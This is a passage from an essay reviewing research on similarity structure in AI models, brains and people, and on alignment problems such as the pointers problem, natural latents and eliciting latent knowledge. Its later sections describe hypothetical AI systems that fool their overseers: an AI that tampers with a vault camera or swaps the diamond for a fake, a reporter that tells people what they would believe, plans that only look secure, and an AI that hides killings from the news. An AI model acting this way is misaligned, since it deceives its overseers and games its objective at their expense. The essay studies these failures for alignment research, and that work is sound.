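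Jha, Zhang and colleagues note in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) that word translation has typically relied on overlapping vocabularies. This overlap makes the task easier, because most words in one list have a counterpart in the other.

### Translating between text models

Jha and colleagues tried a harder task with models that turn a whole passage of text into one vector. Search engines use these vectors to find passages with similar meanings. Two such models give the same passage completely different vectors. The team tried to translate one model's vectors into the other's without any passage that both models had processed.

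Their program, vec2vec, sends vectors from each model into a shared space and out again. Four pressures shape it during training:

- Other networks try to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, and training adjusts the translator until they can't.
- A vector that goes into the shared space and back to its own model must come out nearly unchanged.
- So must a vector that goes to the other model and back.
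- The similarities among a batch of vectors must survive translation.

The team trained each translator on one model's vectors for a million passages and the other model's vectors for a different million, all drawn from the same collection of questions and Wikipedia text. They then translated vectors for new passages and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidate vectors from the other model belonged to the same passage. A random guess would be right about 0.01% of the time. Some pairs of models came from the same family and had vectors that matched almost perfectly without translation, so success on those pairs shows little. Between models from different families, vec2vec was right 82% to 100% of the time.

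Gromov-Wasserstein matching got almost none of these right, even with the full list of candidates. Here the search failed on structures that do match. A search failure is a less likely explanation for the failed match between people with different colour vision, because the same search succeeded within each group.

vec2vec works less well on unfamiliar material. When Jha and colleagues used the translators on medical records, accuracy between different families of models fell to between 1% and 60%. Translation to and from CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, ranged from 0% to 72%. The program also needs a lot of data. In one test, accuracy was 81% when it had 50,000 vectors from one of the models, but 1% when it had 10,000. Training was unstable as well, so the team ran it several times and kept the best result.

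With millions of vectors, a program can use not only the distances among the items it has to match but also where the whole collection is dense or sparse. If a tenth of the passages are about football, each model has a dense region with about a tenth of its vectors, which helps the program align the two spaces. This depends on both models having processed the same mix of topics, which may be one reason translation was worse on medical records.

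### Eight brains

Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, applied a simpler method related to vec2vec to brain scans. Eight people had looked at up to 10,000 photographs each, most of them three times, while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Most of the photographs were different for each person. The team used only these to learn the matching, then tested it on 515 photographs that everyone had seen.

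For each person, the researchers first trained a network to give similar vectors to scans from repeated viewings of the same photograph, which filters out much of the scanner's noise. They then grouped each person's vectors into clusters and matched two people's clusters by comparing the distances between clusters within each person. They used the matched clusters to work out a rotation from one person's space to the other's. After this rotation, the right photograph came first out of 515 in 78% of cases, against a chance level of 0.2%. Combining the rotations between pairs of people into one space for all eight raised the figure to 82%. The best method trained on known pairs of photographs reached 89%, so working without labels reduced accuracy surprisingly little.

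Two people's similarity matrices correlated at only 0.63 on average, lower than the correlation between people's colour judgements and LAB. The photographs probably matched anyway because they differ in far more ways than colours do and the program could learn from thousands of other photographs.

Marcos-Manchón and colleagues note that they used the same network design and training goal for everyone, which may have made the spaces more alike. They also had unusually good scans.

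They had less success linking AI models to brains, even with labels. They fitted mappings from four models' vectors to each person's brain vectors, using photographs that both had processed. With mappings restricted to rotation-like changes, the best model ranked the right photograph first in 29% of cases. More flexible mappings raised this to 51%. On this measure, people's brain responses to photographs are much more like each other than like any tested model's responses.

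### What a successful match rules out

If GPT-4's ratings put the code for red where people put green, and vice versa, the search would pair people's red with the code for green, and checking the matches against the labels would show two errors. GPT-4 matched on 85 of the 93 colours, so at most eight could be out of place. The result also rules out the possibility that GPT-4 and people agree only about broad groups, such as reds and blues, because the search could then match colours within each group only by chance. This makes it stronger evidence than a high correlation, which could occur even if some colours were swapped or the agreement covered only broad groups.

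But researchers still need labels to know whether they have succeeded, because the search only pairs rows, such as row 12 of one table with row 57 of the other. As with an ordinary correlation, the set-up of the experiment determines what the rows are about.

Some mistakes can be detected without labels. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues chose among possible rotations by checking that rotating from one person's space to a second and then to a third gave nearly the same result as rotating directly from the first to the third. A wrong matching will often fail this test, but it will pass if the mix-up is consistent across all the spaces, as when a whole group of systems shares a near-symmetry.

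The systems also had much in common before anyone compared them. The eight people have similar eyes and brains, and the text models all learned from human writing. GPT-4 learned from what people write, and most people have typical colour vision. It matched colour-blind people's structure on only 1.1% of colours, which is the chance level. Colour-blind people and people with typical vision live among the same coloured things, so those things alone can't explain why GPT-4 matches the majority. The match must also reflect how most people see and describe colours. GPT-4 may have learned about colours or about which colours people call similar, and either would lead to the same matching.

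DINOv2's match with language models is better evidence that the world contributes to the agreement, because DINOv2 learned from images without captions and so can't have copied the structure of language directly. But people took the photographs and chose what to put in them. The supplement to *It's a (Blind) Match!* reports weak agreement with language even for untrained networks and raw pixels, and suggests that photographs of animals look alike partly because they often have green backgrounds. Some of the agreement between images and words may therefore come from an object's surroundings rather than the object itself.

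A one-to-one match would also fail to show that a model's concept of a diamond includes cubic zirconia, unless zirconia was among the items. If researchers added it, the model's rows for the two stones would be almost identical, so the search would have little basis for telling them apart, and repeated runs might reveal the problem. This check works only for imitations that researchers think to include.

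## Cases where similarity, reference and use come apart

In most of the matching experiments, the two systems had similar structures and also responded to the same things, so the results can't show whether one depends on the other. Cases where only one of them changes are more informative. The easiest examples come from people, because speakers of the same language often talk about the same things but disagree about which of them are alike.

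### How much people differ

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people in the United States about ten animals or ten American politicians. Each participant got one item as the target and chose which item in each of the 36 pairs of the other nine was more similar to it. For example, people whose target was a finch chose between a whale and a penguin. Every question came up twice, and people gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they weren't guessing.

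The researchers counted the versions of each concept with a clustering program biased toward few groups. It separates people only when their answers differ by more than their own inconsistency would explain. With about 90 people per word, it found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The chance that two random people belonged to the same group ranged from 14% to 70% across the animals and from 13% to 33% across the politicians.

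Marti and colleagues also report that two random people agreed on 50% of judgements on average, with a range of 33% to 62% across concepts. These can't be plain percentages, because two random people choosing between two options agree about half the time when opinion is evenly split and more often when it is uneven, so an average of 33% is impossible. The groups are better evidence, and they also held up in a second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?" Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but opinion was divided on whether seals are graceful.

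Marti and colleagues conclude that even common nouns have many different meanings in the population, but they didn't ask anyone to pick out a seal. In their results, politicians' names produced more groups than animals did, yet "Richard Nixon" refers to the same man for everyone in the experiment. His admirers and critics can disagree about him only because they are talking about the same person. We therefore can't infer how many things a word refers to from the number of groups.

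For some nouns, people who differ about similarity may also differ about which things the noun covers. Marti and colleagues cite the linguist William Labov, who found that people draw the line between cups and bowls at different combinations of height and width. No expert can settle whether a wide, shallow vessel is a cup, so the word may cover slightly different sets of things for different people. But most of us would accept a zoologist's verdict on whether an animal is a seal, and that verdict doesn't depend on whether seals seem graceful.

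*Avoiding Conflict* describes the philosopher Diego Marconi's distinction between inferential competence, knowing how words relate to each other, and referential competence, being able to apply them to things. Some kinds of brain damage impair one and leave the other intact. For example, a patient might still be able to explain how a seal differs from a dolphin but be unable to point to either.

People rarely notice how much they differ. Participants expected about two-thirds of others to share their answer whatever the true share was, even when almost nobody did. These differences also complicate comparisons with AI models, because a human similarity matrix is usually an average over many people. A model could match the average without matching any of the groups that went into it.

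### Animals and colours without sight

People who have been blind from birth differ from sighted people in a more systematic way. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, gave 20 blind and 20 sighted adults cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or in print. Participants sorted the cards into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. The researchers measured the similarity of two animals by how many people put them in the same pile, and correlated the two groups' matrices. They did the same for two kinds of sorting that had nothing to do with appearance:

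| Animals sorted by | Correlation between blind and sighted groups |
|---|---|
| Habitat | 0.83 |
| Shape | 0.81 |
| Diet | 0.78 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 |
| Colour | 0.35 |

Sighted people grouped the polar bear, the sheep and the swan together because they are white, but blind people did not form such groups. This is surprising if blind people learn about appearance by remembering descriptions, because colour was the easiest of the three features for sighted people to put into words. Kim and colleagues think that blind people mostly infer how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings, but not that its breast is red.

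Even so, we have no reason to think that a blind person's word "swan" refers to anything but swans. If she groups swans with crows, she is mistaken about the colour of swans, which she could not be if her word referred to something else. The researchers assumed this too when they matched the Braille card with the printed one because both name the same bird. Colour-blind people are a similar case. In *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*, men with red-green colour blindness named patches of colour almost identically to other men.

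Two people can also know the same fact but give it different weight. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to group them.

Blind and sighted people's judgments still differ when nobody mentions appearance. In *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, Hauptman, Elli and colleagues (2024) asked blind and sighted adults to rate how similar two words were in meaning. Within each category, the two groups' ratings correlated at about 0.93 for actions of the mouth, such as biting, but at only 0.69 for mammals and 0.61 for birds. An AI model whose similarity structure for birds correlates with sighted people's at 0.6 is therefore about as close to them as blind people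 are, and blind people can talk about birds perfectly well.

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked blind people, sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. The estimates of individual sighted people correlated on average at 0.72 with those of a separate sighted group, and blind people's at 0.59. Blind and sighted people's estimates both correlated at 0.50 with GPT-4's. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. The differences between GPT-4's estimates within each pair correlated at 0.60 with blind people's, but their correlation with sighted people's was only 0.23 and not statistically significant.

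Blind people can refer to birds without having sighted people's similarity structure for birds. But they can also hold a book, hear a crow and ask the person next to them what it looks like. Their case doesn't show that a system can refer without any of these other connections, so we can't conclude from it that GPT-4's words refer to things.

Colour words are a harder case, because blind people have never perceived what they refer to. John Locke argued that a blind person who had learned that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" to be a texture. She would then be right that marigolds are yellow but misunderstand what the word is about. The evidence suggests that blind people don't make this mistake. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues describe a blind four-year-old, Kelli, who knew that colour belongs to physical objects and that only the eyes can detect it. *Shared understanding of color among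 sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) found that blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to call bananas yellow, but had a similar understanding of how colours work. For instance, blind people expect that two strawberries are more likely than two cars to be the same colour.

Shared reference therefore doesn't require a close match in similarity. But blind and sighted people agreed about most of what they were asked, and so did the people in Marti and colleagues' groups. None of these studies tested a speaker whose similarity structure had nothing in common with everyone else's, so they don't show whether shared reference requires some minimum of agreement.

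According to *Consensus Paper*, many blind people can also say that red is closer to orange than to green, and they know that colours form a circle. But rotating a circle of evenly spaced colours, like rotating the earlier square of four colours, doesn't change any distance between them, so someone who knew only the order of the colours could still take "red" to stand for green.

### Rotated and scrambled worlds

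Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tried this kind of rotation on GPT-3 and four smaller GPT-2 models, all now very old, which had learned only from text. In the direction task, each "world" was a small grid of zeros with a single 1. The correct answer was "north" if the 1 was at the top and "northeast" if it was in the top right corner. The model's parameters stayed fixed, and the prompt gave it worked examples followed by a new grid to label.

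In the harder of two tests, the examples covered only part of the compass, such as north, east and northeast. The model then had to label grids for directions it had not seen, such as south and west. Patel and Pavlick ran the test in three versions, which this simplified example with four directions illustrates:

| World | North | East | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | top | right | bottom | left |
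| Rotated by 90° | right | bottom | left | top |
| Scrambled | left | right | top | bottom |

In the rotated world, the examples put north on the right. Anyone who knows that south is opposite north can work out that south is on the left. In the scrambled world, learning that north is on the left and east is on the right doesn't help anyone find south, because the directions no longer have their usual relations to each other.

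There are 40,320 ways to place eight directions in the eight outer cells of a three-by-three grid. As with the square of four colours, only eight of these arrangements preserve all the distances, and two examples, such as north and east, are enough to identify the right one. The relations among the words therefore rule out nearly all the possibilities, but further information about those relations could not replace the two examples.

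For colours, the researchers used 367 names, each with a code for its amounts of red, green and blue. The examples included the primary and secondary colours and 57 others from one region, such as the reds, and the test used colours from elsewhere. To rotate this world, they turned the whole three-dimensional space of codes around an axis. The table gives the share of unseen items for which the right word was among GPT-3's top three answers:

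| Words | Original | Rotated | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 64% | 65% | 21% |
| Compass directions | 60% | 61% | 9% |
| Colours | 34% | 36% | 13% |

GPT-3 did as well in the rotated worlds as in the original ones. Memorizing from its training text that north is at the top can't alone explain this, because it would have led to wrong answers once north was on the right. When only the first answer counted, GPT-3 was right about 30% of the time on the compass in both the original and the rotated worlds. The GPT-2 models did no better than picking one of the eight directions at random.

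GPT-3's knowledge of how directions relate to each other, learned from text, was the same in every world. But "north" referred to the top of the grid in one world and the right-hand side in another, and only the examples determined which. The same structure can therefore go with different referents, as it did for the two women on Earth and Twin Earth, so matching structure is not sufficient for shared reference. Here the researchers could also measure how much the structure contributed by comparing rotated worlds with scrambled ones.

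*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) follows up this work by asking models to work out objects' coordinates after the axes have been swapped, rotated or shuffled. It assumes that a robust representation should not be sensitive to such changes. This is a reasonable test of whether a model can reason about directions, but a representation that works equally well in every rotation gives no information about which rotation is the real one.

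Patel and Pavlick conclude that a few examples might be enough to connect a text-only model's concepts to the world. Their results support this for directions and, less strongly, for colours. But the "world" in these experiments was still text, and directions are unusually regular. The scoring for colours was also generous, since it counted "red" as correct for "deep tuscan red", although the same scoring applied to the scrambled worlds.

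When GPT-3 named the wrong colour, it often chose a neighbour, such as "wine" for dark red. On average, its answers were 96 units from the right colour, on scales from 0 to 255, while random colour names were 175 away. The examples had shown GPT-3 roughly where each region of colour was, but not where one shade ended and the next began. In the same way, a few labelled stones could teach a model which region of its space is for gems and which is for pebbles without teaching it to tell diamond from cubic zirconia.

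### Parts of a model that resemble brain activity

A model and people can also have similar structure but use it differently. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, tested whether the attention heads in a language model that most resemble human brain activity are also the ones that solve the task. Attention heads are small components that collect information from earlier words in a text. The study covered 17 models, including Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads.

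The task was to complete a pattern. For the sequence AAABAAA, the next item is B. People saw the patterns as rows of icons while electrodes recorded their brain activity and a camera tracked their eyes. The researchers took the signals from the front of the head just after each look at an icon, averaged them for each of eight patterns, and calculated how different the averages were. This gave a small similarity matrix with 28 distances. The models received the same patterns as words or symbols. Each attention head then got two scores:

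- Its brain score was the correlation between its own similarity matrix for the eight patterns and the human one, which is ordinary representational similarity analysis (RSA).
- Its causal score came from an intervention. The researchers scrambled a prompt so that the pattern disappeared, inserted the output that the head had produced for an intact prompt, and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

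The two scores were almost unrelated. Their average correlation across the 17 models was 0.017, and it was never higher than 0.077. The researchers then switched off heads in order of their scores and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from switching off the same number of random heads. They included a third ranking, which put first the heads whose output depended on the abstract pattern and stayed much the same across languages and answer formats:

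| Heads switched off first | Largest extra loss compared with random heads | Share of heads off at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Highest causal score | 42.6 percentage points | 12.5% |
| Best representation of the abstract pattern | 20.7 percentage points | 19.5% |
| Highest brain score | 12.8 percentage points | 24.5% |

Heads get high causal scores because they affect the answer, so we would expect the model to do badly without the highest-scoring ones. This makes the contrast between the top and bottom rows less striking. The comparison with random heads is more informative. Over the first 30% of heads removed, switching off brain-like heads did more damage than switching off random ones in 15 of the 17 models, so brain-like heads do contribute something. The brain matrix is also small and comes from noisy signals, and noise pushes correlations towards zero. Pinier and colleagues add that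 other kinds of brain data might pick out different heads.

Similarity and use differ more clearly in what the researchers call novelty heads, which attend mostly to the symbol that appears only once. People tend to look at that symbol too, and the heads' attention correlated with human gaze in all 17 models, at 0.37 on average. Yet removing these heads usually lowered accuracy less than removing random ones. In Llama, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 63.5% when the researchers switched off 800 novelty heads, but to below 50% when they switched off 800 random heads. One weakness of the gaze comparison is that in five of the eight patterns, the symbol that appears once is also the answer, so people may look at it because it is unique or because it is correct.

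A structure can survive when performance falls. Another group of heads attends to repeated symbols, and switching off 130 of them in Llama lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. But the heads that represent the abstract pattern still represented it as well as before, and a simple classifier could identify the pattern from their output every time.

The results of switching off attention heads depend on the method used. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines a common shortcut, which erases part of a layer's output after the layer has mixed the contributions of its heads. On a copying task, results from the shortcut and a correct method had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two methods had none of their five most important heads in common. The paper also recommends comparing the results with matched controls, which Pinier and colleagues did, and avoiding measures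 that can hit a floor. Accuracy is one such measure. Llama's had reached zero by the time Pinier and colleagues had switched off the 800 heads with the highest causal scores, so it couldn't reflect any further damage.

Other studies have found a closer link between a component's resemblance to the brain and its use by the model. Pinier and colleagues cite a study by AlKhamissi and colleagues in which the units that responded most to language were more brain-like than random units and mattered for performance. They also cite Merlin and Toneva, who found that training models to predict brain activity poorly made them worse at other tasks. Pinier and colleagues see no conflict, because those studies selected or changed the units in other ways. The results suggest that resemblance to the brain is a weak guide to what a component does, and how weak depends on the task and the measure.

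### A relation that a model uses

Some relational structure does affect what a model says. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied how models name capitals. When GPT-2 Medium works out the capital of Poland, its leading answer midway through the computation is "Poland". A later layer then adds a vector to its internal state, and the leading answer becomes "Warsaw". The researchers added the same vector while the model was processing other countries. With China, the answer changed to "Beijing".

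The same vector worked for many countries, so it encodes something like the relation "capital of", not just the name of one city. But it had no effect in about 37% of cases, and in many others it raised the right city in the model's ranking of possible answers without changing the answer. The model therefore uses this relation, though probably along with other mechanisms.

Williams treats the experiment as evidence of causal sensitivity, one of his two tests for an exploited correspondence. He also suggests, more speculatively, that the added vector is the step from one concept's position to another's, so that the step from France to Paris also leads from Poland to Warsaw. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* offers some support for this, suggesting that the vector may be the one we get by subtracting the vector for Greece from the vector for Athens in the output of certain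 attention heads.

Williams cautions that a model may be sensitive to such steps without being sensitive to distances in general, which are what RSA compares. Two systems can also have similar distances even though a step that works in one fails in the other. Suppose one system places France at (0, 0), Paris at (0, 1), Poland at (3, 0) and Warsaw at (3, 1). The same step, one unit up, leads from France to Paris and from Poland to Warsaw. A second system has the same layout except that Warsaw is at (3, −1). Of the six distances, only the one between Paris and Warsaw changes, and the two systems' distances still correlate at 0.98. But in the second system, taking the France-to-Paris step from Poland leads to a point two units from Warsaw, twice as far from it as Poland is.

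## What tying an AI's objective to one of its concepts requires

Wentworth proposed finding an AI's internal concept for whatever people want and aiming the AI's search process at it. A concept can have the right neighbours at the right distances and still lead the search to the wrong thing, as the step from Poland did in the second system.

### The pointers problem

Most of what people care about is a latent variable, which they infer and never directly observe. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) gives the examples of trees, cars and other people's happiness. We know about these only through sense data such as light and sound, but we don't care about the sense data for their own sake, or about our own estimates. Someone who hopes that a missing friend is living happily may never find out, but her hope is about the friend, not her own future beliefs.

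Suppose an AI tries to learn a man's values by showing him pictures from possible worlds and asking him to rank the worlds. In one of them, a genocide is taking place in a remote country. He will rank that world lower if the pictures show the genocide, probably through news coverage, but not otherwise. The AI could conclude that he objects to mass graves appearing in the news, and choose plans that prevent killings from being reported.

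He could rank the AI's possible actions instead, but he can't work out all their consequences, and his picture of the world may be too inaccurate to predict them correctly. That picture might not even include some of the actions, just as a premodern thinker's would not have included genetic engineering.

Watching what people choose doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a buyer values a diamond at $1,000 and an imitation at nothing, and believes that 90% of the stones that look like diamonds are real. If he can't test a stone and doesn't mind risk, he will pay up to $900 for one that looks right. A second buyer who cares only about the look and values it at $900 will make the same choices. An AI that learned only from the first buyer's purchases would have no reason to prefer diamonds to good imitations.

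An AI built to help the first buyer could plan with his model of the world or with its own. If it uses his, it inherits his mistakes, but its own may not include the things he values. Some of those things may not exist in the world either, since a person can care about the happiness of ghosts. The pointers problem is to find what in the world, or in another model of it, corresponds to the latent variables in a person's model, and to define "corresponds" precisely enough to build an objective on it.

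### One problem or two

*The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), by the researcher Abram Demski, separates five difficulties that discussions of the problem had run together:

- People can't evaluate complicated options well, so someone has to define what it would mean to evaluate them better.
- Nobody can write human values down in full, so a small amount of information has to direct the AI to them.
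- Many different sets of values fit the same behaviour.
- The AI may divide the world into different things from the ones people value, which is the difficulty Wentworth mainly described.
- An AI with the goal of satisfying our values could change them into values that are easier to satisfy.

A commenter on Wentworth's post doubted that finding the right variable would be hard, because a very capable AI will understand English, so an English sentence can pick out the concept. The commenter saw getting the AI to care about the concept as a separate problem and suggested calling it the motivation problem. We could talk to an alien until we agreed on what human happiness is, and the alien might still not care about it.

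Wentworth replied that it isn't enough for an AI to understand what people mean, because people have to build that meaning into a program or a training signal. Suppose an AI's objective is to get a person to press a button, and the person promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion power generator. Even if the AI knows exactly what the person means, it could meet its objective with a design whose dangers the person won't notice until after pressing the button. Wentworth counted writing a good enough specification as part of the pointers problem, but agreed that getting a system to follow it is a further problem.

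The disagreement is partly about how to use the word "pointer". Keeping the two tasks apart helps when we weigh evidence, because a system can have the right concept without acting on it. For example, the small Qwen model described earlier had human-like distances between words, but its written answers often didn't follow them.

Suppose we want to tie an AI's objective to its concept of a diamond. Taken together, these points suggest that five things have to be true:

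1. The AI has a concept that corresponds to ours.
2. People can tell which of its concepts this is.
3. The concept covers the same things as ours, even in unusual cases.
4. The objective depends on diamonds themselves and not on signs of them.
5. Further training leaves all of this in place.

### Whether a corresponding concept exists

A match in similarity structure is most useful as evidence that the AI has a corresponding concept. If a model's distances separate gems from pebbles as people's do, the model at least has something that distinguishes them. The hypothesis of natural abstractions gives a reason to expect more. It holds that many different minds will arrive at certain concepts because of how the world is structured. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth says that abstraction is mostly about the structure of the world. It is a further, substantial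 claim that evolution and training produce systems whose internal organisation reflects that structure.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point to everyday evidence for convergence. Babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out the likely referents before they heard it. The paper then proves a result about when one model's concept must be available in another. Two agents, Alice and Bob, observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and assign the same probability to every combination of observations. Each of them explains the observations with a latent variable, written Λ, and these may be quite different. The result uses two conditions:

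- A latent mediates between X₁ and X₂ if, once we know it, learning X₁ gives us no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- A latent is redundant if we can work it out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it meets both conditions. For example, temperature is a natural latent when X₁ and X₂ are two well-separated portions of a gas that has settled in a closed container. We can measure the temperature from either portion, so it is redundant. Once we know it, we can't learn anything more about how the molecules in one portion are moving from the movements of those in the other, so it also mediates.

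The first theorem is that any latent that mediates determines any latent that is redundant. A redundant latent can be worked out from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, so it is information they have in common, and a latent that mediates has to account for everything they have in common. If Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's mediates, hers is therefore a function of his, whatever else his model contains.

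The second theorem shows that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Suppose her latent mediates, and she wants it to be a function of every mediating latent that Bob might use. Bob could use X₁ itself, because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁ alone and, by the same argument, of X₂ alone. That makes it redundant, and since it also mediates, it is natural. If both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other.

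The theorem is a better basis for optimism than a high correlation because it starts from observations that both agents share, which a comparison of two similarity matrices leaves out. Wentworth and Lorell also expect many systems to converge on natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest summary that lets a system predict one part of the world from another, so a system with limited capacity would benefit from using it.

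Whether a model is guaranteed to contain the concept of a diamond depends on the observations. If we break a stone in two and analyse the pieces, either piece shows whether the stone was a diamond, so any model that fully explains what the pieces have in common must contain the answer. If the observations are instead photographs of the stone from different sides, neither shows whether it is diamond or cubic zirconia. The guarantee then extends at most to something like "clear, sparkling stone", which covers both.

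Even when the guarantee holds, Bob's model may contain Alice's concept only in the sense that some calculation on his latent would produce it, and the theorems don't limit how complicated that calculation is. Wentworth and Lorell also leave the agents to work out which words refer to which latents, which is hard, and note that some pairs of observations have no natural latent.

### Telling which concept it is

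*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) concentrates on finding the right calculation. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video people like. A sequence too complicated for people to follow might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. The AI can predict that video correctly only if its model somehow takes the tampering into account.

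People could therefore train an extra part of the AI, called the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They can check its answers only in simple cases, where they know what happened. Two very different reporters would get all of these cases right:

- A direct translator finds whatever in the AI's model corresponds to the diamond's location and reports that.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and reports that instead.

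The two give different answers only when the AI's plan would fool people, which is when people most need the truth. The human simulator copies any mistakes people make in the training answers, so even one mistake makes it fit those answers better than the other does.

Christiano and colleagues use the term ontology identification for cases where the AI reasons with a network of probabilities and the main challenge is working out how that network corresponds to a person's. Sometimes this would be easy. If the AI represents what is at every point in space, we can find a diamond by searching those points. But an AI might instead predict events from principles about society that don't include individual people. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier mismatches, where the AI's variables are neither more detailed nor more general than ours.

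One remedy is to favour simpler reporters. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only some definitions. But as the AI's model grows, the simulator stays the same size, while the translator's definition of a diamond may get longer with every layer of detail between diamonds and what the AI represents. The simulator may eventually become the simpler of the two. Limiting the reporter's computing time has a similar problem, though Christiano and colleagues thought that a clever choice of training questions might overcome it. They were looking for a method that works in the worst case, so their counterexamples show possible failures without showing that those failures are typical.

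These worries are compatible with the theorems about natural latents. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a follow-up post, assumes that a correct mapping between the two models exists, but warns that a search for any mapping that works could find the human simulator first.

Similarity structure can help narrow the search for a concept in a model. If people already know which of the model's vectors go with sapphires, pebbles and rings, the distances from those vectors suggest where its concept of a diamond should be. But similarity structure can't show whether a state that responds to diamonds in ordinary cases is responding to the stones or to what people would believe about them.

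### Diamonds and signs of diamonds

A comparison with human judgements can even favour the wrong reporter. Take three scenes in the vault: the diamond on its pedestal, a perfect fake on the pedestal, and an empty pedestal. Two scenes have a distance of 0 if a person or a reporter gives the same answer about whether the diamond is there, and 1 otherwise:

| Pair of scenes | People watching the video | Human simulator | Direct translator |
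|---|---|---|---|
| diamond–fake | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| diamond–empty | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| fake–empty | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The human simulator's distances correlate with people's at 1, and the direct translator's at −0.5. Researchers who used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to choose between the reporters would therefore choose the one that is wrong about the fake. If the people knew about the fake, their distances would match the translator's, but then they wouldn't need a reporter.

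Demski instead proposes requiring that people have good reason to believe the AI's estimates follow the true value of what they care about, not people's own estimates of it. If the AI's target were those estimates, it could succeed by fooling people.

His example is depression, which people talk about as one hidden condition, although many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce each other. An AI that modelled every symptom might have no single variable for depression. We wouldn't want it to aim at convincing people that depression had been cured, or to fall back on our cruder model. But we can trust an expert's judgement about who is depressed more than our own, and we could come to trust an AI's in the same way. This trust would rest on evidence about the AI's design and its results, not on a score for how closely its judgements resemble ours.

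### One million plans

A concept that is right about nearly everything can still make a bad objective, because a planner chooses among the plans that the concept accepts. Suppose an AI has 1,000,000 possible plans, of which 1,000 are good. Its concept of a good plan accepts all 1,000, along with 1,000 bad plans that look good. It differs from our concept only on those bad plans, so the two agree on 99.9% of plans, but half of the 2,000 plans the AI accepts are bad. Nearly all of the agreement comes from plans that both concepts reject, so a concept that accepted no plans at all would also agree with ours on 99.9%.

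The outcome gets worse if the AI ranks the plans it accepts and the impostors tend to score higher. Suppose the scores of the good plans and the impostors both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the impostors' average is 1 point higher:

| How the AI chooses | Chance that the plan is bad |
|---|---|
| At random from all 2,000 accepted plans | 50% |
| At random from the 100 with the highest scores | about 90% |
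| The plan with the highest score | more than 97% |

Impostors could easily have this advantage, because a plan that puts all its effort into making the vault look secure can look better than one that also has to keep it secure. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises for it. Demski argues that pointers matter because of this law, and that an approximate version of human values is almost never good enough to optimise.

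For 99% of the accepted plans to be good, the AI could accept only about ten bad plans, so its concept would have to agree with ours on 99.999% of plans. Even that would not be enough if the bad plans scored highest.

The approximate version of the natural latents theorem doesn't remove this problem, because it limits only the average uncertainty. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes which side came up more often in each batch. Both batches usually give the same result, so the result is nearly redundant. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the bias can predict the result with an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits (a fair coin toss has 1 bit). In the example of the plans, half the accepted plans are bad, even though knowing whether the AI accepts a plan leaves an average uncertainty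 of only 0.002 bits about whether it is good, which is sixty times less than 0.12.

Similarity tests would probably miss the impostors as well. One of the test sets described earlier had 128 objects. If researchers drew that many plans at random, there would be an 88% chance that none was an impostor. They could look for impostors deliberately, but they would need some other way to recognise them. Fodor and Lepore pointed out that similar concepts can cover different things, and "grue" shows that even perfect agreement so far doesn't guarantee agreement on later cases.

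### Experiments with human-like structure

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether a human-like similarity structure helps a system learn what people value. People rated 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, for morality and nine other qualities, including fairness and compassion. Other people rated how similar the actions were. A simple learning program then received a language model's similarity matrix for the actions. It learned from feedback on 25 of them and had to choose among the other 25 without further feedback.

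The program generally chose better when the matrix was closer to the human one. For morality, the correlation between how close the matrix was and the average rating of the new actions the program chose was 0.63. The correlation was 0.77 when Wynn and colleagues counted only the similarities between the 25 familiar actions and the 25 new ones, and 0.50 when they counted only those among the familiar ones. A match therefore helps most when it includes the similarities between familiar actions and new ones. The exception was an action's difficulty, where a closer match didn't significantly help with new actions.

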